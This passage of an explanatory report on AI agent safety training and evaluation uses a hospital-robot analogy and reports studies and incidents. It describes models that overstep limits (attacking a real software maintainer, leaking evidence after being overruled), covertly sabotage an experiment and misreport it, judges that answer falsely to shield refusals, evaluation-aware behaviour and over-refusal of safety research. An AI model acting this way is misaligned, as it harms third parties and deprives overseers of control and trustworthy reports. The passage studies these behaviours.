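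The rewriting could have improved several things at once, such as reasoning, thoroughness and tone, so the experiment does not prove that the reasons alone made the difference. It does show that training on conversations about the right subject is not enough.

A hospital could copy the method by training the robot's language model to advise porters. A porter might ask, "The alarm has just gone off and I'm 30 metres from the theatre with a box of blood. What should I do?" The fire officer would need to check the answers carefully. The robot can't learn from advice how to back a loaded cart into a side room, so it would still need drills for that.

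### Stories, documents and later training

Documents and stories together cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator explaining why the AI character acted as it did and how it stayed calm. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the calmness matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work.

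Adding more documents kept helping, up to the largest collection the researchers tried, about 350 million tokens. Models learned the facts in the constitution less well when the researchers turned the same material into questions and answers.

To see whether the benefit would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution, and then each on a different kind of data: general conversations, examples of avoiding harm, or answers about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents stayed ahead, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

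This later training encouraged the same behavior as the documents. In the study by Khursheed and colleagues described earlier, training rewarded violations instead, and a constitution gave little lasting protection. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

They also found an easy way to make training more varied. They took chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, and added tool descriptions and more elaborate standing instructions. The tools were never useful, and the request stayed the same. Models trained with some of these exercises improved a little faster on the staged dilemmas. A hospital could similarly vary the cargo, the ward and the time of day in its drills, even when the right response is the same.

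Most of these experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and the researchers cannot fully explain why the methods work. Anthropic has used the methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not rule out harmful actions in situations they have not tested.

### Asking the model what it would do

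Asking a robot's language model what it would do in a fire is much quicker than running a fire drill, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are poor evidence of how an agent would act. They criticise drawing conclusions about a model's general safety from tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model to judge or choose an action. An agent based on the same model also has tools, memory and feedback from its surroundings, which can change what it does.

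In one of their examples, a model reads that a replacement will take over from it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself to avoid this, and must then say whether it would. A real agent would see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email about a software update, and would have to work out for itself that the update meant its own replacement. The question removes the need for this step, which this report calls triggering. "What would you do if the fire alarm sounded?" has the same weakness, because the robot learns from the question that the alarm has sounded and that this matters.

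Another difference is that a question often offers two or three possible answers, whereas an agent acts through many small steps, each of which may look harmless, and the results of early steps affect later ones. An agent's software may also prompt it to plan and reason at length. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out when working as agents. They call the evidence preliminary and say the question is still open.

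They expect chat-based safety training to carry over badly to agents for the same reasons. The Claude experiments partly support this, since Claude 4's chat-based training had left a gap in its behaviour as an agent. But the conversations about dilemmas were also chat, and training on them closed most of that gap, so chat with the right content can evidently teach an agent something about how to act.

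Even so, a developer can't assume that a model's answers describe its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking a test on models known to have the fault it is meant to detect. The hospital's engineers could deliberately train one robot to ignore alarms, then see whether their questions expose it. If that robot also answers that it would clear the corridor, the questions don't detect the fault.

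### An attack that the model called harmful

An incident at UK AISI let researchers compare a model's answers with its actions. In July 2026, the institute was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the agents also had access to the real internet. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

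In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, but without internet access. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

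With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a much bigger difference, although Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This suggests that an explicit instruction works better than facts from which the model must infer that it should stop. A fire officer should therefore write "do not use the lift" as well as explaining that the power may fail, though a robot that ignored the instruction in 12% of fires would still be dangerous.

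Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

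Mythos 5 often justified the attack by reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. It cited the project's instruction file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers have these too. It also argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment to be artificial, when it really was 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported a conclusion that would let the model finish its task. They suspect that training had favoured models that reason like this, but they didn't have the information about Mythos 5's training they needed to check.

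A hospital robot could have learned the fire plan perfectly and still misclassify a real alarm as a drill because responding to a real fire would delay lunch. Training on drills might make this worse, since every alarm in the robot's experience would have been a drill. The simplest protection is to require the same response to drills and real alarms, so that the robot has no reason to distinguish between them.

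### How common the attacks were

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
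| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. If GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack was too difficult, its score doesn't show that it learned not to attack, and it might attack when the job is easier.

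These results come from cybersecurity exercises, where attacking something is part of the job. The gap may be smaller in other kinds of work. The researchers also had to rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

### When a model recognises the test

A staged scenario can mislead its designers if the model realises it is staged. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Its measured rate of misconduct would be 1%, but its rate in real use, where it never suspects a test, would be 10%.

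The anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described in the previous section, may have run into this problem, because it also made the models more likely to notice tests. The models may have learned to follow the rules in general, to follow them when they suspect a test, or some of both, and we can't tell which from the large drop in covert actions.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents awareness of being tested. Its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below the 96% reported for Claude Opus 4, so most of the apparent improvement remained, but the 0% score had overstated it.

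The newer Claude models in AISI's 100 exercises attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

A model may also behave worse because it notices that its surroundings are simulated and thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% might overstate what it would do on the real internet. But in the July incident, a model made the same claim about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers to take misconduct in a test seriously even when the model says the test is a simulation.

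A hospital robot would probably have fewer clues that a scenario is staged, because a drill uses the real building and alarm. It could still learn to recognize drills if they always happen on the first Monday of the month with engineers standing in the corridor, so some should be unannounced.

### Failures outside the original scenarios

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had reported large improvements on the original blackmail tests. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures in new scenarios, using an AI model to play the people and software around the agent. They then ran several of the scenarios 20 times with each of about a dozen models.

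In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was helping with an experiment on another AI model. It had objected that the experiment would remove that model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader had overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly replaced a file so that the experiment had no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in 8 more. Of the other 11 models tested, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, and it did so once. Most of the 11 sometimes changed or stopped the work without permission but told the team.

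In another scenario, a startup founder was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records to help him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13, and Claude models did so in between 0 and 8. In one run, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and refused to send a misleading notice. In another, it used the founder's laptop to warn the investors without his knowledge. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for refusal in this situation, which rules out both helping the founder and going beyond refusal to warn the investors.

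Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored zero on the original tests, failed in a different way. It was playing an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised the matter with managers, as it should have, and they told it to drop the subject. After the company published the result, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave a nervous junior colleague the evidence and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies.

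These scenarios can't measure how often such failures happen in real use. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they adjusted some scenarios until particular models misbehaved. A model's low score may only mean that they didn't find a version of the scenario in which it would misbehave. But the examples show that a model can pass the blackmail tests and still mishandle other conflicts.

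An agent can also be too cautious. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the work. In the hospital, a robot that stopped delivering whenever a drill seemed likely would never block a corridor, but it would miss deliveries it should have made.

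Passing a few drills proves little. A robot that failed in 14% of fires would still have about a 5% chance of passing 20 independent drills. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 300 drills without a failure, and the result would apply only to fires like the ones it had staged.

### Who marks the test

Developers often use another AI model to judge whether an agent behaved correctly, because people don't have time to read thousands of transcripts. Lynch and colleagues found that this judge can give a false answer to avoid the consequences of a true one. They showed AI judges transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. They asked the judges whether the model had complied, and the correct answer was always no.

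When told in the prompt that transcripts marked as non-compliant would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time. When told that compliant transcripts would be used this way instead, it was wrong 17% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74% and 3%. Judges from other companies were much less affected, but all the transcripts showed a Claude model defending values that Claude judges may share.

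The researchers got better results with a clearer definition, which counted a refusal or delay as non-compliance even if the reasons were ethical. Mythos Preview's wrong answers fell to 7%, although it now gave no usable answer in 76% of cases, mostly because it declined to judge. Opus 4.8 answered correctly 92% of the time. Under the original definition, Opus 4.8 still answered wrongly 17% of the time when it had the option to decline.

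A hospital that uses an AI model to mark its drills should define a pass just as precisely. It should specify, for instance, whether a robot passes if it waits ten seconds before clearing the corridor. The hospital doesn't need to tell the model whether its marks will be used to retrain the robot. The fire officer should check some of the marks against the video.

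## Practising rare situations in simulation

A fire drill disrupts a whole ward, so a hospital can hold only a few each year. In a simulator, engineers can set off the alarm thousands of times, with the robot in a lift, at a fire door or in a crowded corridor, and see the result of each choice. If an alarm went off once in every 1,000 deliveries, the robot would have to make ten million deliveries in the real hospital to encounter 10,000 alarms. The simulated robot can also make mistakes that nobody would risk in a drill, such as blocking a stretcher.

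In simulation, engineers can alter recorded runs, have the operator demonstrate in situations that never came up, or let the robot practise by trial and error, with its attempts scored.

When the operator drives a simulated robot, they see the result of each action, whereas in DAgger they have to judge an action without seeing what it leads to. But at five minutes each, 1,000 simulated alarms would take 83 hours of the operator's time. Someone also has to build a simulator that looks and behaves like the hospital. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one real robot task into many simulated variations for training and testing, which could reduce that work.

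### Altering recorded drives

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, tried to train one of Waymo's self-driving cars by imitation. Their 26 million or so examples came from only 60 days of continuous driving, at about five examples per second. Other software drew a simple map of the scene from above, with vehicles and pedestrians as boxes, and their network used this map instead of camera images to predict the car's path for the next two seconds.

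When trained only to imitate the recordings, the network would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street or hit it, even when there was room to pass. The recordings contained no collisions and gave the network little practice at recovering from bad situations.

Part of the problem was that the network could just continue the car's recent movements, like the braking model in the first section. Bansal and colleagues hid those movements in half of the training examples, so the network had to rely on other cues. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) still lists this "copycat problem" as one of two key challenges in training driving policies.

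The researchers then altered some of the recordings. For each one, a program kept the start and end of a short stretch of driving, but moved the car in the middle by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth path through the new position, so the second half of the path showed how to get back on course. It discarded paths with impossibly sharp turns, but kept those that hit another vehicle or left the road. Altered examples counted only a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

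The network should not copy a path that ends in a collision, so the researchers added penalties. The one for collisions was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

Here $B(x,y)$ is the network's predicted probability that its own car will cover the point $(x,y)$ on a map of $W$ by $H$ points. $O(x,y)$ is 1 if another object is at that point and 0 otherwise. If the network predicts a 40% chance that its car will cover a point where a van is parked, that point adds 0.4 to the sum. Without the altered drives, this penalty would soon have no effect, because a network that has learned to copy careful drivers hardly ever predicts a collision.

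Finally, the researchers tried two ways of making imitation matter less. They either halved its weight or switched it off for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and similar terms. They tested each version in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. Every version could stop at signs and red lights and stay in its lane, but they differed in harder situations:

| Training | Hit a parked car | Recovered after starting off course |
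|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with some past movements hidden | about half | none |
| The same, plus altered drives | about half | about half |
| The same, plus penalties | about half | about half |
| Altered drives, penalties and half the weight on imitation | about half | all |
| Altered drives, penalties and imitation switched off at random | 10% | all |

The altered drives taught the car to recover from some errors, but not to pass a parked car. Only the last version usually managed that, and some of its collisions may have been unavoidable because the car sometimes started out too fast. This version was not the best in the tests with a slow car ahead. In two of those 20 tests, it tried to go round the slow car and grazed the edge of the road.

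On 10,000 recorded examples, the version trained by plain imitation stayed closer to the human driver's path than the last version did, although it drove far worse. Anyone choosing between them on that test alone would have picked the wrong one. A hospital that chose between robots by how often they matched the operator's recordings could make the same mistake.

The researchers also put the last version in a real car, where it behaved much as it had in simulation. They published videos of these drives but no failure rates, and said the system did not yet fully match conventional planning software.

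The hospital's engineers could use the same method, moving the robot sideways in a recording, to teach it to get back to the middle of a corridor, but this would not teach it how to respond to a fire alarm. If they only added the sound of an alarm, the robot would learn to ignore alarms, because the operator in the recording carries on delivering lunch. The recording also needs a new ending. *CAST*, the method described earlier for navigation robots, creates such endings for new instructions. It keeps a recording up to some point, proposes another instruction the robot could have followed from there, and generates the actions to match.

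### Practising against a score

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, had a simulated car practise by reinforcement learning while it continued to learn from human drivers. Training maximises

$$G(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\pi)$$

Here $G(\pi)$ is the car's expected total reward while practising, with later rewards counting for a little less. $\mathcal{L}(\pi)$ is the behavioural cloning loss from the first section, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In situations that the human drivers rarely or never met, the cloning loss has little influence, so the car learns mostly from the reward.

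The reward covered only safety. When the car was $d$ metres from the nearest vehicle, it received $\min(d-1, 0)$, so it lost nothing beyond one metre, 0.5 points at half a metre and a full point on contact. A similar penalty applied near the edge of the road. The car learned everything else, such as smooth steering, by imitation.

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A separate model estimated how likely each scene was to end in a collision or near miss if Waymo's planning software drove it again. The table compares four methods trained on the 10% of scenes with the highest estimates. A scene counts as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

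| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the second method, the car practised driving, but was trained only to resemble the human drivers. Adding the safety reward cut failures on the hardest scenes by 38% relative to that method. Across all scenes, the version with the safety reward did slightly worse, though the difference is small enough to be noise.

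The safer car also covered less ground, so it may have avoided some collisions just by driving more slowly. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car got noticeably further without becoming much less safe.

The choice of training scenes mattered about as much as the reward. Training behavioural cloning on the hardest 10% of scenes instead of all of them cut its failure rate in the hardest test scenes from 9.74% to 5.79%. Before building a simulator, a hospital could look through its recordings for near misses and train on those more often. This won't help with the fire alarm, which isn't in the recordings.

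All these results come from simulation. Lu and colleagues did not test the policy in a real car.

### Finding where a demonstration breaks

Trial and error is a slow way to discover which moments of a task matter. In *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) find these moments by deliberately disrupting successful demonstrations.

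In one simulated task, a robot arm puts a can in a bin. A program replays a successful demonstration, but sends the arm on a detour through a random point, or opens or closes the gripper at a random moment. It then records whether the can still ends up in the bin. A detour on the way to the can usually does no harm, but opening the gripper halfway to the bin drops the can. From enough of these replays, the robot can learn that it must hold the can while moving to the bin.

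A language model lists the stages of the task (reach for the can, carry it, hover over the bin) and which stages can follow which. A network then learns to identify the current stage. It is trained to label the stages so that every successful replay contains only permitted changes of stage and every failed one contains at least one forbidden change. For example, if the arm arrives above the bin with an empty gripper, it has gone straight from reaching to hovering, which is forbidden. In use, a robot that drops the can should therefore detect that it is back at the reaching stage and pick the can up.

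To test this, Wang and colleagues randomly moved the arm or opened the gripper during the task. These disturbances cut success on the can task from 93% to 20% with behavioural cloning, and from 85% to 40% with the stages. The stages slightly lowered success in undisturbed attempts and doubled it in disturbed ones, but most disturbed attempts still failed. Success rates under disturbance were similar for lifting a block (18% with cloning and 39% with the stages) and lower for putting a nut on a peg (3% and 15%).

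The method needs many attempts, a way to reset the scene and a way to tell success from failure. When a real arm traced a path through coloured shapes, a program could reset the scene and label each attempt, so the researchers collected 2,000 labelled attempts in two hours without supervision. In a second task, scooping marbles with a spoon, the scene was not easy to reset, so people had to demonstrate the failures by hand. The robot could go back for more marbles after someone knocked them off the spoon, but the researchers showed this only in examples and gave no success rate.

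A hospital could use this method to discover that the robot must latch its cart before moving off, because a program can check whether lunch arrived. But the fire officer has to say what the robot should do in a fire before a program can check whether the robot did it.

### Scenes on request

For most of these experiments, engineers either replayed recordings or built the simulator by hand. They can now also train a *world model*, a network that predicts what a robot or car would observe next, much like the learned simulator in ReQueST but far more realistic. *X-World* (2026) describes one for driving. The model takes a short video from several cameras and a planned sequence of driving actions, and generates the video those cameras would record if the car carried out the plan.

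The driving policy and the world model can then take turns. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the next views, and the policy responds to them. In *ZYT-World* (2026), engineers can also edit the roads, the other road users and the traffic lights to create rare situations.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced its own world model, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo's model can generate scenes that the company's cars have never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. It generates lidar readings (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images, because Waymo's cars use both.

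Engineers can control these scenes by describing a scene or a change in the weather in words, rearranging the road and the other vehicles, or changing what Waymo's own car does. Changing the car's actions lets them replay a real drive in which it gave way and see whether it could safely have gone ahead. Older simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings break down when the car strays too far from its original route, because they have no images from there.

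Waymo's announcement gives examples but no figures on whether practice with a simulated tornado or flood makes a car drive better in a real one. Waymo's cars had driven over 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, and the company says they make the roads safer. But this record also depends on the cars' sensors, maps and ordinary driving, so it cannot show what the simulated scenes contributed.

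*M4World* (2026) further trained its world model on a few clips of a rare case, trucks hauling trees, and the model could then generate many more. The researchers found that generated data of this kind improved a system's ability to perceive rare objects. This helps because a car has to notice the truck before it can respond, though perceiving it correctly is only part of driving safely behind it.

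Newer models will probably generate better scenes. Google DeepMind has already released a successor to Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes it as the company's most realistic and interactive world model yet. An engineer testing a hospital robot might one day type "smoke in the east corridor, alarm sounding, two patients on foot" and watch the robot respond.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

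A robot that practises in a simulator learns how the simulator works, including the parts that are wrong. For example, it will learn to push through a crowd if the simulated patients always step aside, or to wait behind them forever if they never do.

The cars and pedestrians in the San Francisco study had a fault of this kind. They repeated their recorded movements whatever the simulated car did, so a car behind might drive into it. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures by the policy trained with imitation and reward, and 15 were the simulator's fault because another road user carried on as recorded. The same problem caused 6 of 40 failures by the policy trained with imitation alone, probably because that policy stayed closer to what the human driver had done. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this kind of simulation to stepping into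 a video replay, and argues that simulated traffic must react to the car.

World models can make the traffic react, but they have to learn how from data, and recordings contain few of the rare situations that matter most. In X-World's driving data, the car was driving normally 74.8% of the time and standing still 21.0%, which leaves about 4% for everything else. Waymo partly avoids this problem by starting from Genie 3, which was trained on much broader data. But a video that shows what a flood looks like may not show how deep the water is or when a car would start to float. *HelloWorld* (2026) makes the general point that a practical driving simulator needs more than realistic images.

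Generated video has the same weakness as behavioural cloning. Each frame becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. HelloWorld deals with this by adapting its model to the model's own output, and Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in long simulations.

Practising against a score makes the simulator's errors more dangerous, because the robot searches for whatever scores well. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 ways of getting past a group of patients are safe. The simulator correctly rates all 10 as safe, but wrongly gives the same rating to 1% of the other 990. About half of the roughly 20 ways rated safe are then unsafe, even though the simulator is right 99% of the time.

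The hospital can look for such errors by repeating some of its real drills in the simulator. If the robot clears the corridor in 99% of simulated alarms but in only 12 of 20 real ones, the engineers should find out what the simulator gets wrong before the robot practises any more.

### Choosing the scenes and the score

Even with simulation, someone has to decide what the robot should do and build that into the reward. In the San Francisco study, the reward covered collisions and road edges but not lanes or other traffic rules. Seven of the 40 failures by the policy trained on this reward were collisions after it had strayed into another lane or merged badly. The imitation policy had no such collisions. A reward that leaves something out could cause the same problem in a simulated fire. If it penalises only collisions and late lunches, the robot will keep delivering lunch, however many alarms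 it practises with.

Waymo uses an AI model called the Critic to judge how its cars drive. The Critic checks whether they drive safely, obey traffic law and brake comfortably, over millions of miles of real driving a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. This saves engineers from watching all of that driving, but people still have to decide what the Critic should flag as bad driving.

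Waymo's experience with floods shows how much detail such a decision needs. In April 2026, two months after the company presented its simulated cul-de-sac, one of its cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), but the car was empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles.

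The car had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have prevented this. The filing gives no cause and does not mention simulation, so we can't tell from it whether Waymo's cars had practised on roads like this one. But practice in a flooded cul-de-sac, where a car is barely moving, would not necessarily teach it to stop in time on a faster road. The people designing the simulation have to think of varying the speed limit as well as the water.

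Even well-known situations can remain difficult. In its August list of lessons, Waymo gave a police officer directing traffic by hand as an example of a scene its cars must understand. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already issued a recall after several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

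Engineers can also have a program vary scenes at random, which may turn up combinations they would not have thought of. But the program varies only what they have built into the simulator. Thousands of simulations of one car at a dark traffic light would not have revealed the backlog of requests that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco, because it took a whole fleet to create it. A hospital that simulates one robot in a fire will not find out what happens when 18 robots head for the same holding room.

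## Fallback rules for cases nobody foresaw

However many fires the engineers simulate, the robot will eventually meet a situation nobody listed, such as a burst pipe or a patient's dog asleep in the lift. It then needs a fallback, a rule for what to do when no other rule applies.

### How contracts cope with gaps

Employers have the same problem with people. Economists call an agreement that covers every possible circumstance a *complete contingent contract*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that people can rarely write one, because nobody can foresee everything and drafting a clause for each possibility costs more than it is worth. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later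 and would rather renegotiate then.

Contracts work even when they have gaps, because courts and shared norms fill them. Suppose a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it, because if she broke it she could lose money, her job or her reputation. A robot with the same reward per box has no reason to avoid the vase.

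Telling the robot never to break anything would not solve this. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, most people would sacrifice the vase, though perhaps not if it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI must be able to predict what the people around it would judge wrong, and must treat that judgement as a cost when it chooses. Language models have since become much better at predicting such judgements, but they still may not treat them as a cost. In the cybersecurity incident described earlier, Mythos 5 attacked even though it could usually say that its attack would harm a real person.

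The economics of contracts also suggests caution in rewarding what is easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less of the teaching that tests don't measure. Similarly, a hospital that strongly rewards the robot for bringing lunches on time could weaken whatever it has learned about unwritten courtesies.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a fallback that needs no courts. In its example, a designer named Alice expects her robot to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive in.

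Their robot instead treats the reward as evidence about what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward $\tilde r$ if it leads to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*(\xi)]\right)$$

Here $r^*$ is what she really wants, $\xi$ is the route the robot takes through the training terrain when it pursues $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. No route in training crosses lava, so two candidates for $r^*$ that differ only in how they score lava explain her choice equally well, and the robot has to keep both. It then picks the route with the highest worst-case score across all the rewards it has kept.

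For example, say Alice gives 10 points for reaching the target and takes away 1 for each square of dirt. The short route crosses three squares of dirt and two of an unfamiliar red surface. The long route crosses eight squares of dirt. The robot keeps three possible values for a red square:

| Value of a red square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 17 | 2 |
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| −10 | −13 | 2 |

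A literal robot, which treats Alice's silence as zero, takes the short route for 7 points. A robot that averages the three values with equal weight also takes the short route, because it averages 3.7 points. The cautious robot compares the worst cases, −13 for the short route and 2 for the long one, and takes the long route.

In simulated grid worlds, this method helped the robot avoid lava even when its sensors had no category for it. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target, because the sorting made it harder for the robot to work out which rewards fitted Alice's choice and how uncertain to be about them.

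The same reasoning would help with the fire alarm. Rewards A and B from the section on imitation differ only on runs with an alarm, so the robot would keep both. Carrying on scores −95 at worst and pulling into the holding room scores −21 at worst, so the robot would pull in. But this works only if the robot considers B, so someone has to foresee that a reward might depend on alarms.

The drawback is excessive caution. If the red surface is harmless new flooring worth 0, the robot loses 5 points on every trip by avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. If there is no long route and standing still scores zero, the robot never sets off.

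Standing still is not always safe. A robot that meets water in every direction might stop where it is and block a fire door. The designer has to choose a baseline for the robot to compare its options with, and that choice partly determines what "cautious" means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

### Knowing when to ask

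A robot that asks about everything is useless, so it needs a threshold for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) sets one with a method called KnowNo. The robot hears "place the bowl in the microwave" and sees a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score.

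These scores can be badly wrong, so the engineers first check them on 400 examples with known answers. They note the score the model gave the correct option in each example and rank the 400 scores from highest to lowest. To include the correct option at least 85% of the time, they use the 341st score as the threshold. If that score is 0.2, the robot keeps every option that scores 0.2 or more. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks which one, but if the plastic bowl scores 0.90 and no other option reaches 0.2, it goes ahead without asking.

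The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If a new case comes from the same source as the 400 examples, the score of its correct option is equally likely to land in any of 401 positions. The chance that it lands in the top 341 is $341/401$, or just over 85%. More generally, for an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$,

$$P(\text{correct option is in the set}) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

This is *conformal prediction*, which doesn't assume that the model's confidence is accurate. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold in case their 400 examples happen to be unrepresentative. They assume that the person always answers correctly.

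In tests in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help 67% of the time. Without help, it chose correctly 62% of the time. A weaker language model, tested without the physical robot, also reached 87%, but it asked for help 86% of the time. The guarantee covers only the plan. The arm sometimes failed to carry it out, so the robot completed 76% of tasks.

This guarantee offers little protection in a fire alarm. It averages over all cases, so a robot that gets every alarm wrong can still meet a 99% target if alarms occur in 1 case in 1,000. At that rate, there is also a 67% chance that the 400 examples include no alarm.

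The argument about ranks fails if new cases come from a different source. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each diagnosis is can alone break the guarantee. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), both ordinary conformal prediction and a version built to tolerate limited change missed their 90% target in nearly all cases.

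*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the loss depends on how far the pattern of the robot's errors shifts, so not every change does damage. Starting further from an obstacle may hardly shift that pattern, but a fire could shift it a great deal, and the hospital can't measure by how much until there is one.

### Agents that do not ask

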